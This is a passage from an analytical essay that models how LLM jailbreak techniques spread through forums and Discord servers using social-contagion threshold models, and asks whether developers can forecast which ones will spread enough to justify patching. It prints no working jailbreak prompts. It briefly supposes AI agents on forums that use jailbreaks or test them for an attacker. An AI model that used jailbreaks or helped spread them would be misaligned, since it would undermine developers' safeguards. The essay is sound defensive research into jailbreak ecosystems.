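Copying a posted prompt probably needs the least reinforcement, because users can quickly test it themselves. People seem to rely on others most when a product's value depends on other people using it. In the human data that Feng and colleagues used, friends' use mattered most in choosing a messaging app, while peer support ranked sixth in choosing an energy policy. A copied prompt can be useful even if none of a user's friends use it. The curve could still rise a little before it falls, if a second report helps users decide which prompts to test.

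Learning to write or adapt jailbreaks is different because it takes practice and early attempts often fail. A beginner who knows several successful users has more reason to persist and more people to ask for help. Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for behaviours that take time or effort than it did for joining a forum. However, the people who persist may be enthusiasts who would have learned alone and who happen to know other enthusiasts. Reinforcement probably matters here, but this homophily would make its effect look stronger than it is.

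The case for a threshold is probably strongest when a step could get someone's valuable account suspended. Users can quickly test whether a prompt works, but not whether the developer will suspend their account next week, so they have to rely on other people's reports. This applies mainly to users who know about the risk and care about the account, since someone with a disposable account has little reason to wait.

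If this is right, the popularity view should better forecast how many people copy a prompt, and the threshold view should better forecast skilled or risky use. A single technique could follow both patterns. Thousands of people might copy a prompt after seeing it once, while far fewer learn to adapt it when it stops working.

### The records that would settle it

To draw an exposure curve for jailbreaks, a researcher needs records of when each account viewed reports of a technique and when it first used the technique, including accounts that never tried it. The records should also show how many different people posted the reports. Patch dates and each account's earlier use of jailbreaks should be included to help separate influence from shared events and similar tastes.

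Forums usually have the data on who viewed a jailbreak, while AI developers have the data on who used it. A website that offers prompts together with a model could record both, but its record of views would be complete only if visitors hadn't seen the technique elsewhere. If the true chances of adoption were 2% after one sighting and 3% after two, a study would need roughly 3,800 people at each stage for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

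Even a clear rise could come from homophily or from mixing communities, so an experiment would be more convincing. A website could randomly show visitors either one or two genuine user reports about a harmless prompt and record who tried it. Because the groups are random, homophily couldn't explain a difference between them. But the experiment wouldn't test prompts that put users' accounts at risk, where reinforcement seems most likely to matter.

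## Do the assumed thresholds match real communities?

An experiment could show that some people wait for a second report before trying a jailbreak, but a simulation needs a threshold for every user. Modellers usually draw these thresholds from a uniform or normal distribution, keep them fixed, and assign them at random across the network. These choices are convenient, and until recently there were few measurements to check them against.

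### A few enthusiasts and many who never adopt

Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, measured thresholds directly. They offered 399 people seven "products" that were actually lotteries. Adopting a product meant drawing a ball from an urn, which earned 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange, while declining earned a guaranteed 100 points. For each product, participants chose what they would do if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had adopted it, and their choices affected their pay. In 93% of cases the answers fitted a threshold, meaning that a participant who would adopt after a given number of peers had done so would also adopt after any larger number had.

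Many people would adopt regardless of what their peers did, and many others would never adopt, so the thresholds didn't form a bell curve. The proportions depended on the product. When 90% of the balls were blue and all were visible, 83% of participants needed at most one adopting peer. When the researchers hid the colours of half the balls, only 36% did.

*Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani, 2024) found similar variety in thresholds estimated from people's choices among energy policies and messaging apps. Peers could sway 20% of the decisions about policies and 61% of those about apps. For one policy, the thresholds clustered at 0% and 100%, with few in between. When tested on choices the researchers had held back, the estimates predicted better than random thresholds, which are easy to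 beat.

Nobody has run such an experiment on jailbreaks, but interviews give some idea of the most eager users. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave, including researchers, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. Many were motivated largely by curiosity or play, while others had a professional interest or hoped to reduce harm. According to *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025), some compared the activity to a trance in which they lost hours trying prompts. A person who enjoys the attempt has little reason to wait for proof that a prompt works. The interviews also took place within about two months of ChatGPT's release, when there were few earlier users to follow.

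These people paid attention to one another, and many borrowed ideas from others' prompts. But borrowing an idea is different from waiting to use it until a certain number of people have.

The interviews can't show how common such enthusiasts are. Inie and colleagues first approached the people who were most active in online discussions, then asked each of them to suggest others. This method would have missed anyone who tried one jailbreak and lost interest. None of the participants admitted to criminal aims, so the interviews also provide little evidence about people who break models for illegal profit.

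In the 2023 jailbreak forums, most sharers posted once and a few continued for months. This pattern fits a population with a small committed core, but it is weak evidence about thresholds because a threshold determines when someone starts, not how much they post afterwards. Feedback can also produce extreme inequality. Foote, TeBlunthuis and colleagues (2020), in *How individual behaviors drive inequality in online community sizes*, report that r/AskReddit had more than 680,000 contributors in January 2017, while the median subreddit had three. Their simulation reproduced such inequality when people heard about communities from members and preferred large or growing ones. Similarly, a few jailbreakers might post so much because their early posts attracted attention.

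The most plausible distribution of jailbreak thresholds is still a mixture of a few enthusiasts with thresholds near zero, a middle group that wants some evidence first, and many people who will never adopt. The last group could be the largest. In *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016) studied a paid Skype service that fewer than 6% of active users adopted in seven years. In their model of its spread, 73% of users would never adopt it, but they chose that figure to fit the data and didn't observe anyone refusing.

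### How a mixture can stall

Suppose two forums both have a mean threshold of 40%. In the first, thresholds follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. In the second, 6% of members will try a technique immediately, 60% will wait until a tenth of the forum uses it, and 34% will never try it. If the last group counts as having a threshold of 100%, the mean is

0.06 × 0% + 0.60 × 10% + 0.34 × 100% = 40%

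The table applies Granovetter's rule to both forums. It gives the percentage of members who use the technique.

| Round | Normal curve | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 | 6 |
| 15 | 23 | 6 |
| 20 | 43 | 6 |
| 25 | 99 | 6 |

The normal forum starts with slightly fewer users, but somebody with a slightly higher threshold is always ready to follow. The mixed forum stops at 6% because the next members have a threshold of 10%. If a video persuaded another 4% of members to try the technique, use would jump to 66% and stop there.

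Adoption can also spread under a mixture of thresholds when it would stall under a normal distribution with a similar mean. If thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 20 points, adoption stops at about 3% of the forum. A forum with 6% enthusiasts, 57% who adopt once 5% of members have, and 37% who never adopt has almost the same mean, but adoption reaches 63%. The outcome in a mixture depends mainly on whether there are enough enthusiasts to reach the middle group's threshold, which can't be determined from the mean.

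### Thresholds in adoption records

Researchers have long tried to estimate thresholds from records of real adoption. In 1996 Thomas Valente defined a person's threshold as the share of their contacts who had already adopted when that person did. This let him separate people who adopt late out of caution from people who adopt late because few of their contacts have.

*Introduction to the network diffusion model and the motivation for netdiffuseR* summarises three older field studies that Valente used. One followed 125 doctors in four Illinois cities as they began to prescribe a new drug over 18 months. The others covered family planning among Korean women over 11 years and new farming practices in Brazil over 20 years. The doctors' adoption dates came from pharmacy records for the first three days of each month. A doctor who first prescribed the drug on the fifth would not appear until at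 least the following month. If more colleagues had adopted it by then, the doctor's threshold would seem higher.

The thresholds of people who never adopt are even harder to measure. In one Brazilian community, only 29% of farmers had adopted by the end, and we can't tell from the records how many adopters the other 71% would have needed to see. Tanase and colleagues similarly point out that people who did adopt might have done so even if they had seen fewer adopters.

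*The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) examines this second problem in detail. Suppose a member visits a Discord server on Monday, sees that one friend has used a jailbreak, and doesn't try it. On Thursday the member returns, sees that four friends have now used it, and tries it. The member's threshold could be two, three or four, but researchers usually record it as four. The number of adopters a person had seen when they acted is an upper limit on their threshold. To set a lower limit, researchers also need a record of an earlier visit when the person saw fewer adopters and did nothing.

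The usual method inevitably gets thresholds wrong in some groups. If one of three mutual friends adopts unprompted and the other two each wait for one friend to adopt, whichever of them adopts last will already have two adopting friends, and so will appear to have a threshold of two instead of one. Berry and colleagues also simulated a network in which everyone except the initial adopters had the same threshold, 20% of their contacts. The usual method produced thresholds spread almost evenly from low to high, and about 10% of people seemed to need all of their contacts to adopt first.

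They then studied 50 hashtags used by 3.2 million people on Twitter. The threshold was uncertain in 21% of adoptions overall, but in 9% for people who had seen one adopter and 34% for those who had seen two. For 19 of the hashtags, the upper limits implied that a second exposure made adoption more likely, while the lower limits implied that it made adoption less likely. The problem was worst when adopters were closely connected and adopted in a short period, conditions one would expect when a new jailbreak appears on a Discord server.

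Berry and colleagues propose measuring thresholds only for people who adopted after the number of adopters they could see had risen by exactly one. A model of how these thresholds relate to people's other characteristics can then estimate everyone else's. In simulations, the usual method's errors were 3 to 8 times the unavoidable minimum, and this approach reduced them to less than 1.4 times that minimum. But few people may qualify, since only about 13 of 983 adopters did in the densest simulated network.

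The Skype study has the same problem. Karsai and colleagues found an average threshold of 19% of a user's contacts, but they counted all the contacts who had already adopted, so the true figure for these adopters is probably lower. They could also measure only people who eventually paid for the service, who were presumably more willing than the rest. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

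For jailbreaks, even the upper limit could be wrong. A forum archive might show that a user had seen one report before posting, when the user had also watched a video and heard from two friends in a private chat. The method works only if the researcher knows every place where people see reports.

### How many thresholds would be enough?

Suppose a forecaster could measure thresholds exactly. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, adoption jumps when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. An estimate of a standard deviation *σ* from *n* people has a standard error of about *σ*/√(2*n*). To find *σ* to within 1 percentage point at two standard errors, the forecaster needs

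*n* = 2*σ*² = 2 × 12.2² ≈ 298

people. Shen and colleagues found 183 accounts that had shared jailbreaks on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Exact thresholds for all of them would give a margin of about 1.3, so an estimate of 12.2 would be consistent with anything from 10.9 to 13.5. Adoption stalls at the lower end of that range and reaches everyone at the upper end.

This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the mean. In this example, raising the mean by one point raises the critical standard deviation by about 0.65, so errors in the mean matter too. Allowing for both errors increases the required sample to about 550 people. The sample would also have to be drawn at random from the whole forum, because people who post jailbreaks are almost certainly more willing to join in than the average member.

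The experiment by Lazzaro and colleagues had more than enough participants for the simpler calculation, but it measured thresholds in steps of 25 percentage points, which is too coarse to distinguish a standard deviation of 12 from one of 13.

A mixture could be easier to forecast. In the example above, the forecaster needs to know whether enthusiasts make up more or less than 10% of the forum. If their true share is 6%, a random sample of 300 members would estimate it with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, which is enough to conclude that adoption will stall. The forecaster would still have to know that the middle group's threshold was 10%, and any sizeable group with thresholds between 6% and 10% could change the result.

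### Thresholds can change

Most simulations give each person one threshold for the whole run. Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2024) found evidence against this in *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior*, which measured support for affirmative action among more than 5,000 US adults. After federal support for the policy changed, people's thresholds shifted, even though their beliefs and perceived benefits did not.

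Tanase and colleagues use a simple formula that suggests how thresholds for jailbreaks might change:

threshold = *R*/*γ*

Here *R* is a person's resistance, meaning how much they would prefer not to adopt if nobody else had, and *γ* is how much more attractive adoption would become if all their contacts adopted. Suppose a forum member has *R* = 6 and *γ* = 20, which gives a threshold of 30%. A tool that makes the jailbreak easier to use might reduce *R* to 4 and the threshold to 20%. A wave of account bans might raise *R* to 12 and the threshold to 60%. The member would never adopt if *R* rose above 20, and would adopt immediately if it fell below zero. Bans and better tools could therefore move people between the three groups in the mixture.

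No study appears to have measured how either affects jailbreak users. The lottery experiment offers some indirect support. Among people willing to adopt at all, thresholds were 1.43 peers lower (out of four) for the more attractive products, and hiding half of the balls raised thresholds by 1.05 peers. Bans probably make a jailbreak less attractive and more uncertain, and both changes should raise thresholds.

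Some people were consistently more cautious than others across products. Lazzaro and colleagues found that the product and participants' measured traits explained 35% of the variation in thresholds, and that allowing for lasting differences between participants raised this to 60%. A simulation might therefore be reasonably accurate if it raised or lowered everyone's threshold after an event but kept roughly the same people at the cautious end.

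### Where the enthusiasts are

The position of low-threshold users can matter as much as their number. Suppose 100 people are split evenly among ten servers. Ten people are enthusiasts who will try any jailbreak, and everyone else waits until two people on their own server have tried it.

| Position of the ten enthusiasts | Final number of users |
|---|---|
| One on each server | 10 |
| Two on each of five servers | 50 |
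| All on one server | 10 |
| Placed at random | About 30 on average |

The thresholds are the same in every row. Some clustering helps the jailbreak spread because enthusiasts can persuade others together, but too much clustering leaves them with nobody to persuade. A simulation that places enthusiasts at random produces an intermediate result, which could be too high or too low for a real community.

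Lazzaro and colleagues placed their measured thresholds at random in simulated networks, and they caution that real spread may differ if low-threshold people are clustered or unusually well connected. The Skype data partly support random placement, since thresholds were distributed similarly among users with few contacts and users with many. But this doesn't show whether people with low thresholds tend to know one another.

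Jailbreak enthusiasts probably cluster, because they join the same servers. Inie and colleagues described the people who openly published jailbreaks as a fairly small community, and found participants through one another's recommendations. But that method selects people who know one another, so it can't show how strongly enthusiasts cluster.

### AI agents as users

AI agents may increasingly act alongside people on forums, which could change the mix of thresholds. Feng and colleagues found lower thresholds among agents than among people with all five language models they tested. In their simulations, replacing 20% of the people in a network with agents based on GPT-3.5 raised support for energy policies to 1.14 times its level in a people-only network, and adoption of messaging apps to 2.22 times.

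In a mixed population, a few agents could have a much larger effect. If agents that try every technique replaced a random 5% of members in the forum that stalled at 6%, initial use would rise to 10.7%. That would be just enough to meet the middle group's threshold, and about 68% of the forum would eventually adopt the technique.

This requires agents to use jailbreaks and tell others. The agents in the experiments were language models that Feng and colleagues had asked to answer a survey as particular people, and none had to decide whether to break a developer's rules. An agent that refused to use jailbreaks would count as a member who never adopts. An attacker's agent might test every prompt on a forum and report the results only to its owner. That would increase use without persuading anyone else. Even the direction of the effect is therefore unclear.

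### Different rules can fit the same curve

Modellers who can't measure thresholds often calibrate them, which means adjusting them until the simulated adoption curve matches the real one. A good match is weak evidence for a threshold model, because a modeller can choose a threshold distribution *F* that makes Granovetter's rule exactly reproduce any record in which use rises from one round to the next.

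Take the earlier forum where one exposure is enough and each user shows the technique to one random member a day. If *r* is the current share of users, the share the next day is

*r* + *r*(1 − *r*) = 2*r* − *r*²

A threshold model with *F*(*x*) = 2*x* − *x*², which has a mean threshold of one third, produces exactly the same curve from the same starting point.

The two models make opposite predictions if the forum then hides half of all reports. In the first, use becomes

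*r* + *r*(1 − *r*)/2

the next day, so it still spreads to everyone, only more slowly. In the second, members see only half of the adoption, so the share willing to use the technique is

*F*(*r*/2) = *r* − *r*²/4

This is less than *r*, so nobody new adopts. A forecaster who had only the original curve could not tell which would happen.

Zhang and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion*, reviewed 43 papers that used real data in simulations of how innovations and information spread. They warn that different parameter values can produce similar curves of total adoption, and that even a model with few parameters can fit past data too closely to predict new data. Few of the studies rigorously tested their models on data they hadn't used for calibration, and fewer still tested them on later data.

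The review cites four studies that calibrated a model on an earlier period and tested it on a later one. One used 60 days of data on purchases in an app to predict the next 30. Another used individual households' decisions to predict the adoption of rooftop solar panels in San Diego County, and its predictions were good. A rival model calibrated on total adoption appeared to fit the earlier data too closely. Zhang and Vorobeychik had worked on the successful solar model, so they weren't neutral judges of it. Their review is about ten years old, and practice may have improved since.

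According to the review, Karsai and colleagues chose the share of people in their Skype model who would never adopt so that the largest connected group of adopters had the right size, and they didn't check the model against independent data.

A field experiment in Malawi is more encouraging. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2020) used maps of village social networks and threshold simulations to choose which farmers should learn about a new technology, then observed adoption in 200 villages over three years. The results were consistent with many farmers needing to learn from several people before adopting. Because the researchers chose the farmers first, they could not adjust those choices to fit the outcome. But they had network maps, which nobody seems to have for jailbreak users.

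Matching several patterns at once can also rule out some models. Foote and colleagues simulated people joining communities only because they heard about them from others, only because they expected to benefit, or for both reasons. Only the simulation with both reasons came close to reproducing Reddit's unequal community sizes. A jailbreak simulation could try to match the total number of posts, the share of prompt families that die out early, and the usual delay between platforms. Other combinations of rules might still fit all three, so the simulation would also need to be tested on later data.

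### Inputs for a jailbreak simulation

A simulation of jailbreak users would need at least the following inputs.

| Input | Status | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of public posts | Measured | The 2023 collection from 14 sources |
| Size of a forum | Measured | Membership counts, which include inactive members |
| How well a prompt works | Measured | Tests on particular versions of a model |
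| Number of people using a technique | Lower limit only | Users identified in one set of chat logs |
| Overlap between platforms | Lower limit only | Accounts with matching usernames |
| A poster's threshold for sharing | Upper limit only | Earlier posters on the same forum, if the person saw no reports elsewhere |
| Thresholds for use | Guessed | Experiments with lotteries, apps and policies |
| Share of people who never adopt | Guessed | The figure fitted to Skype |
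| Who sees whose reports | Guessed | None for individual users |
| Effect of bans and better tools on thresholds | Guessed | Indirect evidence from other decisions |
| Length of a round | Guessed | None |

The measured inputs mostly describe the jailbreak and the forum, while the guessed ones describe how people decide. Researchers could replace some of the guesses by asking a random sample of forum members whether they would try a harmless technique after seeing no reports of success, one report, two reports and so on. Lazzaro and colleagues encouraged honest answers by linking them to payment, and a forum survey could do the same with a small reward that depended on whether the technique worked. But a survey, like an experiment on a website, wouldn't reproduce the fear of losing a real account.

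## Can a tipping point be forecast?

A simulation with many guessed inputs might still help a developer choose what to patch, depending on which of three kinds of forecast the developer wants. An advance forecast is made before anyone has posted the techniques, and identifies which ones will spread. A growth forecast predicts whether a technique that already has some users will gain many more. A tipping forecast gives the level of use, or the date, at which spread will begin to sustain itself.

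Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, complain that people cite success with easy predictions as evidence that harder outcomes are just as predictable. For example, a film's opening weekend predicts its total takings well, but a studio can't use it to decide which film to make.

### Tipping points in the laboratory

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and put in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates, who kept using a different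 name whatever their partners did.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the other players adopted it. Two groups of the same size differed by a single confederate, and most of the other players adopted the new name only in the group with the extra confederate.

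Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a simple rule: players remember their last 12 or so partners and choose the name that would have paid best with them. This can be written in much the same form as Granovetter's rule. If *c* is the confederates' share of the group and *x* is the share of all players using the new name, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*(*x*(*t*))

where *g*(*x*) is the chance that most of a player's last 12 partners used the new name, with a coin toss to settle ties. If *c* is 20%, use of the new name levels off at about 21%, because very few of the other players happen to meet enough confederates to switch. If *c* is above about 24%, nothing stops the rise and nearly everyone switches. The researchers' own simulations put the limit at 24.3% for large groups.

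The model agrees impressively with the experiment, but the result isn't a pure forecast, because the researchers estimated the memory length of 12 from the players' behaviour in the same experiment. A different memory length would have moved the tipping point. The researchers also warn that 25% isn't universal. Earlier estimates for other settings ranged from 10% to 40%.

There is even less reason to expect the 25% figure to apply to jailbreaks. The players were paid to agree with one another, while a jailbreak user gains little from using the same prompt as everyone else.

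In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) tested a threshold model more directly. In their laboratory societies, people's preferences changed gradually until a norm that had once suited them became harmful. Each person had to weigh what they would gain by abandoning the norm against what they would lose by standing out. In 96% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether a society would abandon the norm.

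According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers needed a laboratory because existing data on real changes can't be used to identify which models predict tipping. In a laboratory, they can set the costs and benefits and observe societies that fail to change as well as those that succeed.

### Tipping points in American neighbourhoods

Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping points in US census data on neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people in more than 100 metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000. For each city and decade, they searched for a minority share above which a neighbourhood's white population grew much more slowly or began to fall.

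Anyone who searches noisy data for a sharp break will probably find one, even if it arose by chance. Card and colleagues therefore used a random two-thirds of each city's neighbourhoods to locate the tipping point and the other third to test it. The break also appeared in the test third. Just above the tipping point, the ten-year change in the white population was lower by about 12% of the neighbourhood's initial population in the 1970s, 14% in the 1980s and 7% in the 1990s.

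Most tipping points were at minority shares between 5% and 20%, but they varied greatly from city to city. Pittsburgh in the 1980s showed a smooth pattern with no obvious tipping point.

This test shows that a tipping point found in some neighbourhoods also applies to others in the same city and decade, but not that anyone could have forecast it. A forecaster in 1980 would have known only the tipping points of the 1970s. With the researchers' preferred method, the correlation between cities' tipping points was 0.46 from the 1970s to the 1980s and 0.59 from the 1980s to the 1990s. A city's previous tipping point would therefore have explained about 21% of the variation between cities in the 1980s and 35% in the 1990s. Errors in locating the tipping points probably lowered these figures, but a forecaster would have had to work with the same errors.

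Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census data and concluded that Schelling's model largely failed. He found more white flight from neighbourhoods that began with a high share of white residents than from mixed ones, whereas the model predicts that mostly white neighbourhoods above the tipping point are stable. He objects that Card and colleagues tested only for instability near the tipping point. A sharp break there can't confirm the model's predictions about neighbourhoods far from it.

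Easterly first assumed the same tipping point everywhere, then let it vary with neighbourhood characteristics, whereas Card and colleagues estimated a separate one for each city. If cities differ as much as those estimates suggest, Easterly's shared curve could smooth out the breaks.

In later work, Card and the same co-authors found that tipping went in only one direction. Neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents instead of becoming entirely white. A jailbreak could similarly keep a modest number of users for months without dying out or spreading widely.

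The three successful studies all relied on information that nobody outside an AI company has about jailbreaks.

| Study | What the researchers knew or controlled | What a jailbreak forecaster would need |
|---|---|---|
| Centola and colleagues | The number of confederates, who met whom, and the payment for each choice | The number of committed promoters, who sees their posts, and what users gain |
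| Andreoni and colleagues | How the costs and benefits of leaving the norm changed | The costs and benefits of using a technique, and how patches and bans change them |
| Card and colleagues | The make-up of thousands of neighbourhoods at the start and end of each decade | The number of users in many forums, including those where a technique failed |

An AI company's own logs would supply only part of the last row, because they don't show which forum a user came from.

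### The same song in eight worlds

A different problem with advance forecasts is that the same product can succeed or fail by chance. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

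Every song started with no downloads, and the worlds contained similar people. Yet a song's share of downloads differed more between these worlds than between groups who chose independently. The difference was larger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see one another's choices.

A song's quality still affected how well it did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by the song's popularity among people who couldn't see the download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

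Jailbreaks might be easier to forecast than songs in one respect. It is much easier to tell that a prompt never works than that a song is dull, so a forecaster could test new prompts and rule out many of them. It would be harder to predict which of the working prompts will become the most popular, because an early lead on a ranked list could decide that.

Real events happen only once, so nobody can rerun them to measure the role of chance. Martin and colleagues instead asked how well they could predict the spread of links on Twitter with a very large amount of data. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015, trained a model on the first three weeks and tested it on the last week. The model predicted how many times other users would retweet each tweet, using only what was known before it was posted.

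They measured success by *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

| Information used | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Content of the link, including its past success | Below 0.05 |
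| Basic facts about the person posting, such as number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| Everything, for all tweets | 0.42 |
| Everything, for tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

The poster's past success was by far the most useful predictor, and on its own it predicted almost as well as all the information combined. This makes jailbreaks harder to forecast, because nearly four-fifths of the accounts in the 2023 data shared only one jailbreak and so had no track record. A forecaster could still use the records of the few accounts that posted for months.

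More than half of the variation remained unexplained, either because the model lacked useful information or because the outcomes depended on luck. To see how much luck could matter, Martin and colleagues simulated simple contagion on a network of seven million people. They repeated each cascade 1,000 times from the same person, with the same reproduction number, and measured how much the results differed.

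When every product was equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious, *R*² was about 0.93 at realistic settings. It fell to 0.60 when the products' reproduction numbers varied by about 15%, even though the forecaster still knew each one. More contagious products produce larger cascades, whose sizes depend more on luck. In another set of simulations, *R*² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of the reproduction number rose from 20% to 30%.

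An error of 30% would be remarkably small for a jailbreak that nobody has posted yet. A developer can test how often a prompt works, but the reproduction number also depends on how many people each user tells, and there is no obvious way to measure that beforehand.

These limits apply to forecasts of exact size. A few enormous cascades have a large effect on *R*², so a model with a low *R*² might still identify a group of techniques that is more likely than average to spread. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades but was almost exactly right on average. A developer handling hundreds of techniques could find such a model useful, even though it would often be wrong about individual techniques.

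### Forecasting from early growth

Forecasts get better once a cascade has started. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) tracked photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 and counted their reshares over the next 28 days. They used the first five reshares of each of 150,572 photos to predict whether it would reach ten.

They chose doubling because it is close to an even bet. On Facebook, the share of photos reaching *k* reshares that went on to reach at least *x* was roughly

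*k*/*x*

Cheng and colleagues predicted whether photos with five reshares would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right half the time, but their predictions were right 79.5% of the time. Predictions based only on the timing of the reshares were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for those based only on the content of the photo and its caption. Photos that people reshared quickly tended to keep spreading. Accuracy also improved with the number of reshares, so it was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

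This is a real success, but doubling is a modest target. By the same formula, only one in 20 photos with five reshares would reach 100, which takes more than four doublings. A forecaster who predicts the next doubling well could still be poor at identifying which photos will reach 100.

The researchers also repeated something like the eight-worlds experiment with real data. They found 983 sets of identical photos that different people or organisations had uploaded. Copies of the same photo often differed greatly in popularity, as the songs did. But when the researchers looked at how ten copies from each set began to spread, they identified the most successful one almost 50% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even if chance decides which copy gets an early lead, a forecaster can use that lead to help predict which copy will spread most.

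Accuracy would probably be lower for jailbreaks. Most of the photos came from the pages of companies, celebrities and other public figures, whose cascades were the easiest to predict. For photos from ordinary users, accuracy was slightly below 70%. Facebook also recorded exactly when people saw and reshared each photo, whereas a forum archive records only posts.

A forecast might also come too late. Cheng and colleagues left out photos with fewer than five reshares. In the 2023 jailbreak data, most prompt families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families lasted an average of 42 days. A family might be nearly over by the time it had five posts to analyse.

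In 2025, Gasmi and colleagues built a scoring system for jailbreaks that combines technical features of a prompt with signs of its spread in online communities. They report 78% classification accuracy, which is similar to the Facebook result. But their system didn't forecast growth, because the data were a single snapshot with no later outcomes to predict.

The Facebook and Twitter studies are about ten years old. Newer models may reduce errors by making better use of the same data, but they could not reduce the differences in how popular the same song became in worlds that started out identical.

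### Warning signs before a tipping point

A forecast might instead use how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. Some systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, an effect known as critical slowing down. If the number of jailbreak users on a forum took a day to return to normal after a small disturbance last year and takes a month now, the forum may be close to a jump in jailbreak use.

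Granovetter's rule shows why. Since each round multiplies a small gap from equilibrium by the slope *s* of the threshold curve, the number of rounds needed to close nine-tenths of the gap is

*n* = ln(0.1)/ln(*s*)

As *s* approaches 1, this number grows without limit. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* presents a refined version of the model in which tipping is a saddle-node bifurcation. At this point, a stable equilibrium meets an unstable one, both disappear, and the slope is exactly 1.

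The table applies the formula to Granovetter's bell-curve example. The mean threshold is 25%, and use jumps once the standard deviation passes about 12.2 percentage points.

| Standard deviation | Lower equilibrium (% of members) | Slope | Rounds to close nine-tenths of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 7 |
| 12.2 | 5.5 | 0.91 | 24 |

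The equilibrium gives little warning, since use rises only from about 1% to about 5%, but the recovery time increases 16-fold. Use would also fluctuate more, and each round would resemble the previous one more closely. If small random disturbances keep hitting the forum, the correlation between one round and the next is roughly equal to the slope *s*, so a forecaster could estimate *s* without measuring any thresholds.

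That requires a long record. An estimate of the slope *s* from *n* rounds has a standard error of about √((1 − *s*²)/*n*). A forecaster would need about 70 rounds before the change and another 70 after it to distinguish a slope of 0.72 from one of 0.91 at two standard errors. If a round lasts a day, that is almost five months, more than three times as long as the average small prompt family lasted.

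The record also has to come from a period when other conditions were stable. A patch, a new model or a sudden influx of members would change the level of use for reasons unrelated to thresholds. A slow trend, such as growth in the forum's membership, would make successive days look alike and could produce a false warning.

Even a perfect record might contain no warning signs. These signs appear when an existing equilibrium gradually becomes unstable, but a new technique starts with no users and no equilibrium. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 13, use spread from no one to everyone without settling in between. An outside event, such as a popular video, can also push use past a tipping point in a forum that had shown none of these signs.

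People must also be willing to stop using a technique that still works. Otherwise, use won't fall back after a rise, and a forecaster could measure recovery only after something had reduced the number of users.

Social behaviour is also hard to forecast because people can change their minds long before they change what they do. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that changing first often puts people at a disadvantage, even when others share their reasons to change. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* gives the example of footbinding in China, which remained the norm for centuries despite government efforts to end it and then disappeared within about 30 years. While nearly everyone follows a norm, a forecaster has little variation in behaviour to measure.

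Critical slowing down therefore seems a poor way to forecast individual jailbreaks. It might work better for a more stable quantity, such as the share of a large forum's members who use any jailbreak, if a developer or platform kept daily counts for several years.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose a forecaster had a fairly good test for new prompt families, one that flags 80% of the families that will grow large (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those that won't (its specificity). In the 2023 data, 11 of 131 families, or about 8%, grew large.

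| | Will grow large | Will stay small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8.8 | 24.0 | 32.8 |
| No alarm | 2.2 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| Total | 11 | 120 | 131 |

Only 8.8 of the 32.8 alarms, or 27%, would be right. The test would be correct for 80% of all families, but always predicting failure would be correct for 92%. The specificity would have to rise to about 93% for half of the alarms to be right.

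A test that is usually wrong when it raises an alarm can still be worth having. Let *C* be the cost of patching a technique and *L* the loss that the patch would prevent if the technique were going to spread widely. If the probability of wide spread is *p*, then patching saves *pL* on average and costs *C*. The developer should therefore patch when

*p* > *C*/*L*

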